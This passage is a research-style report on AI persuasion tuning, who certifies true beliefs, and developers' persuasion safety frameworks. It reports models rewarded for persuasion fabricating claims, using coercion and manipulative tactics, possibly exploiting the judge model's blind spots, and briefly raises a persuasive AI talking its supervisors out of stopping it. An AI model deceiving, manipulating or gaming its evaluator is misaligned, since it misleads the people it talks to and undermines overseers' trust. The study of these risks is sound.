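The mildest remedy was to describe 42 tactics to the models and tell them which 11 were unacceptable, including fabrication, threats and false claims of authority. This reduced the number of unacceptable tactics per trial by 6% in one model and 14% in the other. First training the models on examples in which a model had argued without any unacceptable tactics reduced the number further, by as much as 45%. Much of the improvement disappeared once the models were then trained only to change beliefs. Sometimes a model used a tactic in its reply even though its written reasoning had correctly identified the tactic as unacceptable.

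Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each unacceptable tactic, equal to the reward for moving the juror by 30 percentage points. The number of such tactics fell by 55% to 57%, and by 60% to 72% in models that had also trained on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini. These models still became more persuasive, but by much less than models trained without the penalty. With both the penalty and the clean examples, the shift in the juror's belief grew by 31% in one model and 49% in the other. Without either, it grew by roughly 75% and 130%, although those models started from simpler instructions.

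Rewarding models for both persuasion and honesty reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. Most of the drop in unacceptable tactics came from less coercion, while fabrication and distortion were harder to train away. Models taught to recognise fabrications learned to do so almost perfectly, but they went on using unacceptable tactics about as often as before.

The same AI model played the juror and identified the unacceptable tactics, and its findings determined both the penalty and the final score, so some of the improvement may have come from learning which tactics that model missed. An AI juror may also be easier to fool than a person, which could be why fabrication helped in these trials but not in the British experiments. The prosecutor also had to seek a conviction in every case, however weak the evidence. A model trained only on well-supported conclusions would have more honest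 material to use, and it might face a smaller trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. An experiment to test this would need human listeners, and it would be more informative than any of these for people who want to promote true beliefs.

Reply selection could combine the two goals more simply if a separate fact-checker discarded every draft containing a false claim before the predictor chose. The most persuasive combination in the British study made roughly three claims per reply, and 70% of them were accurate. If errors occur independently, about 34% of drafts (0.7³) would contain no false claims, leaving about four of every 12 to choose from. With six claims per draft, only one or two would remain. The filter would favour shorter replies, which would probably be somewhat less persuasive but easier for a listener to check.

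#### Training for approval

Ordinary training on human approval can have similar side effects. *Machine Bullshit* reported a rise in paltering after such training. Wei and colleagues cite research in which models trained this way became more deceptive, and their dishonesty sometimes spread to unrelated subjects.

Even if an operator never tunes a model for persuasion, its developer may have done something similar by accident when rewarding it for general approval. Approval also depends on the model being useful and correct, whereas a persuasion reward measures only the change in belief. Training for persuasion is therefore likely to harm accuracy more than the same amount of training for approval, but no study has compared them directly.

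### Small models and changeable sides

Persuasion tuning could also give people with few resources access to highly persuasive models. In the second British experiment, reply selection raised the effect of a small Llama model from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above the 8.6 points for GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg on how "very small, widely-available models" can become as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". Many models the size of this Llama model can run on a laptop.

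The small model didn't match GPT-4o on its own. The predictor that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o running on OpenAI's service. Imitation, which changed the small model itself, raised its effect to only 6.7 points. Someone who wanted to avoid commercial services would have to build a predictor from an open model, and the study didn't test how well that would work.

A model trained to persuade by reinforcement learning needs no predictor afterward, because its persuasive habits are built in. Wei and colleagues used small Qwen models that anyone can download, and showed only that such models can learn to persuade another AI. Still, small open models could plausibly be turned into cheap persuaders, and limits on the largest models would do little to prevent that. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates that training a model with ten times as much computing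 power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive, less than half the gain from the GPT-4o update.

A model tuned to persuade can also easily be made to argue the opposite side. In the British experiments, one line of the instructions named the position to argue for, and the same predictor picked replies for both left-wing and right-wing positions. If someone stole a model that a health charity had tuned to defend vaccines, they could make it attack vaccines by rewriting the line naming its position. A model trained only on true claims might be worse at defending false ones, but the charity shouldn't rely on that, because the prosecutor models also used their courtroom tactics when giving nutrition advice.

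The harm from such a theft depends on which method the charity uses. With reply selection, most of the added skill is in the predictor, which the charity can keep on its own servers, so a stolen copy of the arguing model is no more persuasive than the version anyone can download. If the charity instead uses reinforcement learning to build the skill into the model, a stolen copy has all of that skill.

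### Whether truth-promoters need tuning

These results support an argument against tuning a truth-promoting model to persuade. The operator can instead write good instructions and supply reliable sources through retrieval. The original DebunkBot had no persuasion tuning. In the British study, telling the model to use facts added 2.3 points over the plain instruction, as much as reply selection added to the open models.

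Instructions alone are not a safe alternative, though, since that same instruction caused some of the largest losses in accuracy. Retrieval should help, because a model that is given documents depends less on memory. But the prosecutor models had all the evidence and still fabricated about one claim per trial before any persuasion training. They were small models, and a larger one would probably do better. An operator would still need to check the model's claims separately and measure accuracy as often as persuasion.

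Defenders of tuning can reply that dishonest persuaders will use it anyway, as defenders of AI persuasion argue more generally. Researchers have published the methods, and new ones keep appearing. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), for example, describes a reward that tracks a listener's beliefs during the conversation and gives 3 points at the end if the listener accepts and minus 3 if the listener refuses. The formula could also penalize the model if the listener feels pressured, but the experiments did not include this penalty.

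Even so, an honest charity would not necessarily benefit from tuning. Averaged over both experiments, reply selection made commercial models only 0.6 points more persuasive, on top of an effect of nearly 10 points. A charity that can use a leading commercial model would gain very little, and it would have to check for new errors and guard the predictor and its training data. Tuning helps people far more if they have to rely on a small open model, perhaps because no company would knowingly serve them. A few honest groups also have to rely on one, such as those that can't send users' private beliefs to an outside company, and they have the best case for tuning. They would also need the most checking, since about 29% of the small Llama model's claims were inaccurate before any tuning.

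## Who decides which beliefs are correct

Before a conversation starts, someone has to choose which conclusion the AI persuader should argue for. Checking every claim it makes doesn't settle that choice. The person, body or procedure that chooses the conclusion is the certifier. Every persuader meant to promote true beliefs has one, even if it is only the operator relying on their own opinion.

The certifier's job is much easier for some questions than for others. The composition of contrails is a settled fact. How a new virus spreads is contested science until enough evidence comes in. Whether 16-year-olds should vote is a question of values, which evidence can inform but not settle. Public arguments often mix these kinds of questions. Someone who opposes a vaccine mandate may be wrong about the vaccine's risks and still hold a reasonable view about how much the state should demand of people.

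### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations choose a public claim, investigate it using primary sources, data and interviews, and publish a verdict with their reasons. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 749 claims that the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact had both checked between 2016 and 2022. The two sites gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. The researchers attributed nearly all the differences to rating scales, emphasis, timing or slightly different wording, and found one real contradiction, though that figure depends on their judgement of what counts as a contradiction. Even when they merged "mostly false" with "false" and "mostly true" with "true", the sites still differed on 25.8% of the claims.

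Fact-checkers agree less on vague or political claims. Lee and colleagues describe earlier research in which fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt. The shared claims were also only about 6% of what each site checked, so the choice of claims matters as well as the verdicts. Fact-checkers who got every verdict right could still give readers a false idea of which party lies more by checking one party more often. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side. An AI persuader that relied on fact-checkers would face the same distrust.

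Fact-checkers also depend on whoever distributes their work. Under Meta's programme for Facebook and Instagram, as PolitiFact describes it, fact-checkers chose which posts to examine, and Meta showed people fewer of the posts they found false. Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending the programme, and has since closed it in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). Whether or not he was right, one company's decision ended the fact-checkers' influence over what Americans saw on its platforms.

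Meta's replacement for fact-checking relies on notes that users write and rate. It is testing these notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, does not consider the notes a sufficient replacement. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

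### Expert consensus

An operator could instead defer to what most specialists accept. In a 2016 survey by Christine Shearer and colleagues, 76 of 77 atmospheric chemists and geochemists said they had seen no evidence of a secret spraying programme. Such consensus is the best available way to certify the answer to a settled question, partly because a scientist who overturned it would become famous.

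Official advice is a less reliable guide than scientific consensus, though an operator could easily mistake it for that consensus. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". In July, 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to recognise that the virus could spread through the air. By the end of April 2021, the WHO accepted in its public guidance that the virus could travel beyond close range in badly ventilated rooms. An AI persuader that relied on the original post would have argued people out of a correct belief during the months when opening a window might have protected them.

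The World Health Organization had given a firm answer while there was still little evidence. Facebook made a similar mistake in February 2021, when it began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, after the US government reopened the question of the virus's origin. Facebook had treated the question as settled too early, though its reversal didn't prove the claim true.

Experts can also come to serve the interests of, for example, an industry that funds their research or a government that appoints them to its committees. An operator could reduce both risks by accepting only conclusions that researchers in several countries have upheld for years. The AI would then have no conclusions to promote about a new epidemic, at a time when people may most want guidance.

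### Automated checking

Only AI systems are fast enough to check every sentence a persuader produces. In the largest British study of AI persuasion, an AI checker's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That correlation is high enough to identify a persuader that often makes things up, but it gives less assurance about any single claim.

An AI checker may also make the same mistakes as the AI it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who learned about the subject separately.

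In some conversations, an AI with outdated information denied that anyone had murdered Charlie Kirk. A checker with equally old information and no web search would probably have approved the denial. Searching the web would fix that error, but the checker would then depend on the pages it finds, and whoever chooses its sources could influence its verdicts. Searching can't settle a value question, so there a checker can only report what people think or adopt someone's opinion.

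### Crowd rating

Community Notes leaves the decision to volunteers on X. A simple vote would favour whichever side had more voters, so X uses a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Wojcik and colleagues, who developed it when the platform was still Twitter, predict each person's rating of a note as follows:

predicted rating = overall mood + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

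A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Overall mood is how readily raters approve of notes in general, and leniency is how much more readily a particular rater does. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways, so it accounts for approval that comes from taking sides. Note quality is the approval that these three terms don't explain. In the version that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes, a note becomes public when its quality reaches 0.40.

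In an invented example, a hundred people rate each of two notes. The overall mood is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of 0, and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

| | Helpful ratings from +1 raters | Helpful ratings from −1 raters | Overall approval | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Note B | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.3 |

For note B, the +1 raters' average rating is 1 and the −1 raters' is 0. If *q* is the note's quality and *v* its viewpoint, then 0.2 + *q* + *v* = 1 and 0.2 + *q* − *v* = 0. Adding the equations gives a quality of 0.3, and subtracting them gives a viewpoint of 0.5. Note A has a quality of 0.6 and a viewpoint of 0. More people approved of note B, but X would publish only note A. The real algorithm estimates all these numbers together from past ratings, without asking about anyone's politics, and pulls the scores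 of rarely rated notes towards zero.

The formula measures broad approval, so a note that repeated a mistake common to both sides could score well. In practice, published notes seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. But the system still can't publish notes that confirm a post. *Fact-check?* traces this to March 2022, when Twitter stopped giving such notes any status because raters often said the post didn't need a note.

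X's algorithm also recognises only one kind of disagreement, because it places everyone on a single line that in practice runs from left to right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, which they interpreted as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely split people politically, X published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement along this second line and 11.7% of those with the most. A note on chemtrails that cites the Environmental Protection Agency could easily go unpublished, because it might satisfy both left and right but not people who distrust the agency. Adding a second line to the model would not be enough to get such notes published, since they scored low on quality with one line or two, and some may simply be less helpful.

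#### Delay and conformity

Most Community Notes are never published, and many others appear late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that raters reached agreement on only 11.5% of notes, including those they agreed to reject. Published notes appeared on average 65.7 hours after the post. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) gives an average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until someone writes a note and another 7.2 hours until raters reach a verdict. These studies cover different notes and periods, and a few very slow notes can greatly raise an average, but even the shortest delay is long for a viral post.

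Community Notes lose much of their benefit because they appear late. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a note reduces reposts by 46.1% once it is attached, but by only 11.6% over the post's whole life.

A crowd is useful as a certifier only if its members judge independently. Since September 2022, Community Notes raters have gained standing when they agree with the final verdict on a note and lost it when they disagree, and new members need enough standing before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after this change, and that those who remained rated less distinctively. Elon Musk bought Twitter a few weeks after the rule began, which could also have changed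 who took part and how they voted. However, people who had been rating before the change shifted more than people who joined after it, which supports the idea that some were adjusting their votes to keep their standing.

Coordinated groups can also manipulate crowd judgments. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, estimated that a small group could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes on X over the threshold for publication. X has since added defences.

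#### Notes written by AI

AI has made Community Notes faster and much larger. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI systems wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that 18.0% of their notes became public, more than double the rate for human-written notes. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the public notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By June, 52% of public notes came from a single system called the Community Writer, built by SpaceXAI, the company that runs X and Grok.

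Raters seem to like these notes for good reasons. In the trial by Li and Bakker, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all judged AI notes more helpful than human ones on average, though the difference was smallest among right-leaning raters. They tended to say the AI notes had better sources and more neutral language. The advantage was particularly clear for posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent for posts with AI-generated images and video.

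Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI, emphasize that human raters still decide which notes appear, and that the Community Writer must follow the same rules as outsiders' systems. But its developers trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful. Another model discards drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and the system deletes some published proposals after as few as three ratings. This resembles reply selection in persuasion tuning, except that the target is raters' approval instead of a change in belief. It could make notes clearer and better sourced, or only make them seem so. The company's evaluation can't show which happened because it measures approval, speed and reach, not accuracy.

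People may also be checking notes less than the raters' formal authority suggests. In June, 42% of the posts with a public note had no note written by a human. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it, though some may not have had time to write a better one. X publishes its algorithm and ratings, so outsiders can look for manipulation, but one company now controls the platform, the scoring rules and the most prolific note writer.

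### The developer

If an operator names no one else to certify which beliefs are correct, the company that built the model does so by default. It chooses the training data and writes both the rules for the people who rate replies and the model's standing instructions. For *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. He could also move a model to the position he wanted with a modest amount of further training on partisan text. In 2025, Sean Westwood and colleagues asked about 10,000 Americans to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. Respondents thought most models leaned left, though less so when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

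A model's political lean on taxes or policing suggests that developers' choices affect its answers to value questions even when nobody intends it, and that someone who wanted to change those answers would not find it hard. A model with such a lean isn't necessarily wrong about contrails.

Grok's history in 2025 shows how quickly a developer's staff can change what a chatbot tells the public:

- **February.** Users discovered an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI, which then developed Grok, blamed an employee and removed it.
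- **May.** Grok began to raise the idea of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation, and started to publish them.
- **July.** After xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated, it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and withdrew the changes.

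Users caught all three because the results were so crude. A slight bias is much harder to notice. Only a systematic audit revealed that Grok's explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side. Costello and colleagues warn that if designers instructed their models to mislead the public, the models would comply and probably succeed. Publishing a model's instructions helps outsiders check for this, but it would not reveal a bias introduced in training.

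### The state

Governments already certify many facts through statistics offices, drug regulators and courts, and people mostly accept the results. These bodies work best when ministers can't dictate their conclusions. In the US, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency explains that contrails are ice, while Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, has lent support to the chemtrail theory with an investigation. An AI persuader that took its position from whoever was in office might have to change sides after an election, even on a settled fact.

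In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate about history and science and acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma they should not favour. In December, the White House budget office told agencies to write both conditions into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procedures.

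Few people would object to the order's definition of truth-seeking, but the government also judges whether a model meets it, and the only dogma the order names belongs to the government's political opponents. A later government could keep the wording and name a different dogma. The order covers only what agencies buy, so companies can still sell other versions to the public, but maintaining a separate model for one large customer is expensive. China's rules go further. Since 2023, they have required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so the state certifies values as well as facts.

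### How often a certifier has to be right

The effects that Costello and colleagues measured also give a rough idea of how accurate a certifier needs to be, though they didn't study certifiers and this is only an illustration. If the certifier is right with probability *p* and the AI has to argue accurately, the expected gain in points is:

11.0*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*)

The arithmetic is the same as for the share of the audience that debunkers need to reach, so the gain is positive once *p* passes about 0.29 with the truth constraint, or about 0.48 without it. On these figures, even a certifier that was wrong two times out of three would do slightly more good than harm if the AI had to be accurate.

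That break-even value is far too low. The loss is only 4.6 points because GPT-4o could often recognise the theories as false and had few true facts to support them. Neither limit would reduce the loss if the model shared the certifier's mistake. A model trained on official health advice from March 2020 would have argued that COVID-19 was not airborne as strongly as it argued for anything else, while following its instruction to be accurate. The loss would then be close to 11.0 points, and the break-even value would rise to 0.5.

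The average also hides the risk of relying on a single certifier. Suppose 1,000 independent advisers and one AI service each answer about nine in ten questions correctly. If they all move their listeners 11 points toward the answer they give, the average gain in both cases is 8.8 points toward the correct answer. With independent advisers, about 100 give the wrong answer to any given question, and their listeners can easily hear the right one from someone else. If everyone uses the single service, they all move 11 points in the wrong direction on one question in ten, leaving fewer people who might notice the error.

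A popular AI persuader would concentrate power over belief even if its operator were honest. To misuse that power, someone would need to gain control of the one certifier that decides which beliefs are correct, rather than win over thousands of editors, teachers and doctors as before. People would also find the takeover harder to discover, because the persuader would be answering their doubts.

#### Accuracy depends on the question

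A certifier's *p* varies by question. On settled factual questions, such as those about contrails, the *p* of expert consensus should be close to 1, and fact-checkers and automated checkers can usually follow that consensus. Crowds are often right too, but they may take days to agree or never agree. Developers and states add little here beyond the power to distribute or suppress the answer.

Only specialists can weigh most of the evidence on contested science, and they may have to say that nobody knows yet. Fact-checkers and AI checkers can report that uncertainty but can't resolve it. Broad approval from a crowd is poor evidence about how a virus spreads. These are the questions people most want settled, so a persuader could be much less accurate in practice than its record on easy facts suggests.

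*p* has no agreed meaning for value questions. A crowd can find a statement that people on both sides accept, and an elected government can decide what the law will be, but neither makes the people who disagree mistaken. An operator could still use AI to correct a false factual claim in a debate about the voting age or vaccine mandates. If the AI then argued for one side, it would be campaigning, even if its facts were accurate.

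Requiring several certifiers to agree would help if their mistakes were unrelated, but they are often related. If they were unrelated, two certifiers that were each right nine times in ten would agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions and be right about nearly 99% of those. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of Community Notes refer to at least one fact-checking source. AI now writes about half of the notes that appear, and AI checkers may find the same articles when they search the web. Four certifiers could therefore agree because they all relied on one original report.

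### Rules against falsehood

Forbidding only clear falsehoods is one way to avoid relying on an official version of the truth. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Their standard depends on whether a statement is true, not on whether the system believes it, partly because it is unclear what an AI believes. They also worry that training a model only to be sincere could reward it for coming to believe convenient falsehoods.

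"Truthful AI" suggests two kinds of institution to enforce a standard of truthfulness for AI systems. Adjudication bodies would rule on challenged statements, and certification bodies would assess whether a system was reliably truthful before and after its release. Companies could set these up themselves, or governments could require them by law.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that every method of judging truth makes errors, and that political interests could capture the judges and use them for censorship or propaganda. Even honest judges might gradually entrench public opinion, so that people stopped correcting old mistakes. The paper therefore recommends letting AI systems put forward unconventional theories, provided they remain truthful, and warns adjudicators against relying too heavily on earlier rulings. It also recommends that the standards for AI not affect how freely people may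 speak.

These safeguards would have helped in the dispute over whether COVID-19 was airborne. In March 2020, an AI could have reported that the World Health Organization had ruled out airborne transmission and that some scientists disagreed, and an adjudicator could have changed its position as the evidence grew. But a rule against negligent falsehoods would not have stopped a persuader from using the official position to talk people out of their doubts. Most specialists could have defended each of its statements at the time, and the rule restricts what an AI asserts but not how hard it tries to persuade people.

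## What AI developers and laws allow

Anyone who runs an AI persuader on a commercial model must follow the developer's rules as well as the law. Hardly any of these rules depend on whether the belief being promoted is true. Before release, some developers test how persuasive a model is and may withhold one that is dangerously persuasive. After release, usage policies and laws restrict deception, political campaigning and bots that aren't disclosed as bots.

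### OpenAI's persuasion tests

A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's first, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, covered persuasion, cyberattacks, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. It defined critical persuasion as content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Until 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model it rated above medium, as Goldman and Kahn report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

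In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk in every category it assessed except persuasion, which barely reached medium. OpenAI had compared the model's political articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall, but it did better than the professionals' articles in three of twelve comparisons. In a separate voice test, conversations with the AI were about 65% as persuasive as conversations with people.

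In later tests, models replied to old posts from r/changemyview, and people rated these replies against human replies to the same posts. By January 2025, OpenAI's recent models were scoring between the 80th and 90th percentiles. In two other tests, a model tried to con another model out of money or trick it into saying a code word. These two tests are easy to repeat, but like the courtroom experiments by Wei and colleagues, they use an AI target, which may be easier to fool than a person.

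In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports. It was available in ChatGPT but not through the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI's safety report on the system linked its absence from the API to the company's plans to rethink how it assessed persuasion, and also said that the system was too slow and expensive to be well suited to mass disinformation. OpenAI later corrected the report to say that its persuasion research was unrelated to its plans for the API. The episode is therefore poor evidence that concern about persuasion ever delayed a product.

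### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
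4. The harm is new, so nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.
5. The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It added that many of the risks need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling AI content.

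Persuasion could meet the severity criterion through many small effects. For example, if an AI campaign talked two million people out of a vaccine that would have saved one in every thousand of them, 2,000 people would die. Persuasion is also measurable, since researchers have measured it many times, although nobody can run an experiment to see whether it leads to mass deaths.

OpenAI has a better case on the last two criteria. Propagandists could already reach millions of people in 2021, and AI seems to make persuading each voter only somewhat cheaper. Persuasion also works slowly enough for others to respond. In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on political opinions had disappeared five to ten months later. In the conspiracy experiments, a corrective conversation undid the effect of arguing for a theory. However, a correction can't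 undo an election result or bring back someone who died after refusing a vaccine.

#### Critics and defenders

Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed like a mistake given that models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that it ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained more broadly that companies may give a risk lower priority just as their models come close to posing it.

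An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, because the risk is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a chemical attack. The debunking trials support his view that the risk is less clear-cut. Refusing to release any highly persuasive model would also block the best tool for debunking, whereas nerve agents have few legitimate uses.

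Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a "research category", the framework's label for capabilities that OpenAI studies but doesn't formally track. This criticism is stronger than the complaint about tracking, because OpenAI created research categories for risks that don't yet meet the five criteria.

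Some persuasive abilities appear in the framework under other names. One research category, long-range autonomy, includes tricking people as part of a cyberattack. Another covers models that undermine their own safeguards, for example by deception. Neither category covers persuading the public, but both relate closely to the concern that a persuasive AI could talk its supervisors out of stopping it.

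#### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI has since added harmful manipulation back to its policy documents, but in a weaker form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in use by May 2026, sets out how the company meets its obligations under California law and a European code of practice. The framework lists manipulation as one of four major risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

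The document defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch a network of fake accounts that a laboratory test would never reveal. But it works only on OpenAI's own services, and a slow campaign may never produce a "single incident" for anyone to report.

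On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons: a model called Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither reason has much to do with persuasion, so the rewrite may not add it back to the framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's critical rating.

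### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe harm more likely. Before public release, a model that reaches this threshold needs safeguards and a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

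Google DeepMind agrees with OpenAI that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself. DeepMind concludes that models capable of manipulation therefore don't need the most expensive protection against theft, whereas OpenAI cited the need for society-wide solutions when it stopped tracking persuasion. DeepMind also calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. The April 2026 version added a lower level that triggers earlier action for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

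The threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. A model that could persuade millions of people to drop a false belief about vaccines could probably also persuade them to adopt one. If a model reached the threshold, Google might still be able to offer it for debunking, but would need safeguards against its use to spread false beliefs. DeepMind can also consider whether a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If all the leading models became dangerously persuasive at about the same time, each company could argue that its own release added little risk.

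Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro did not come close enough to the threshold to trigger an alert. The model was more effective than a comparison without AI but not significantly more effective than earlier models. That result is little evidence of how the model behaves when someone asks it to mislead people. The same model agreed to nearly every extreme request in the tests by Kowal and colleagues.

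### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

DeepMind's tests grew into nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and how much it changed people's beliefs and actions. A developer that measured only the change in belief couldn't tell whether a good explanation or a frightening one had caused it.

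In each study, some participants read one-sided information cards, and two other groups talked with the AI for at least five rounds. The AI had a hidden goal in both groups, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics with one group. For the other, they didn't mention these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

Participants who had discussed a policy could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to a charity. Those in the finance studies could invest a bonus in line with the strategy they had chosen, and those in the health studies could trade it for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

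An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, attacks on outsiders, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their surroundings, and attempts to make them doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had been told to manipulate. At least one also appeared in 8.8% of replies when the model had been told not to deceive, so a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation.

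Telling the AI to manipulate people often made no detectable difference. In the policy studies, both versions of the AI changed minds more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Honest operators may therefore lose little by forbidding such tactics. However, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening people's existing views on investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements.

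People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the AI's position, while those who encountered attacks on outsiders were more likely to. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

The eight tactics also don't include false claims or the selective use of true ones. A model that calmly invented statistics, or left out every inconvenient fact, could get a perfect score. So the results are more useful for detecting emotional pressure than for showing that a debunking bot argues honestly.

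The AI was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the version not told to manipulate strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's health safeguards may have made it dull, since participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. The health cards also contained supposed reviews from focus groups, which may have been unusually convincing. A choice between two invented supplements is a poor guide to arguments about vaccines, which many people already have strong feelings about.

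Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. A developer that tests only British and American participants could therefore misjudge the risk elsewhere. King writes that DeepMind is exploring ethical ways to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs, the kind that most debunking bots try to change.

### What Anthropic tests

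Anthropic has studied persuasion but has not made it a reason to hold back a model. In 2024, it had people rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument written by a person or by one of its models. Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, was about as persuasive as the human writers. The most persuasive arguments were written when the model was told it could make things up.

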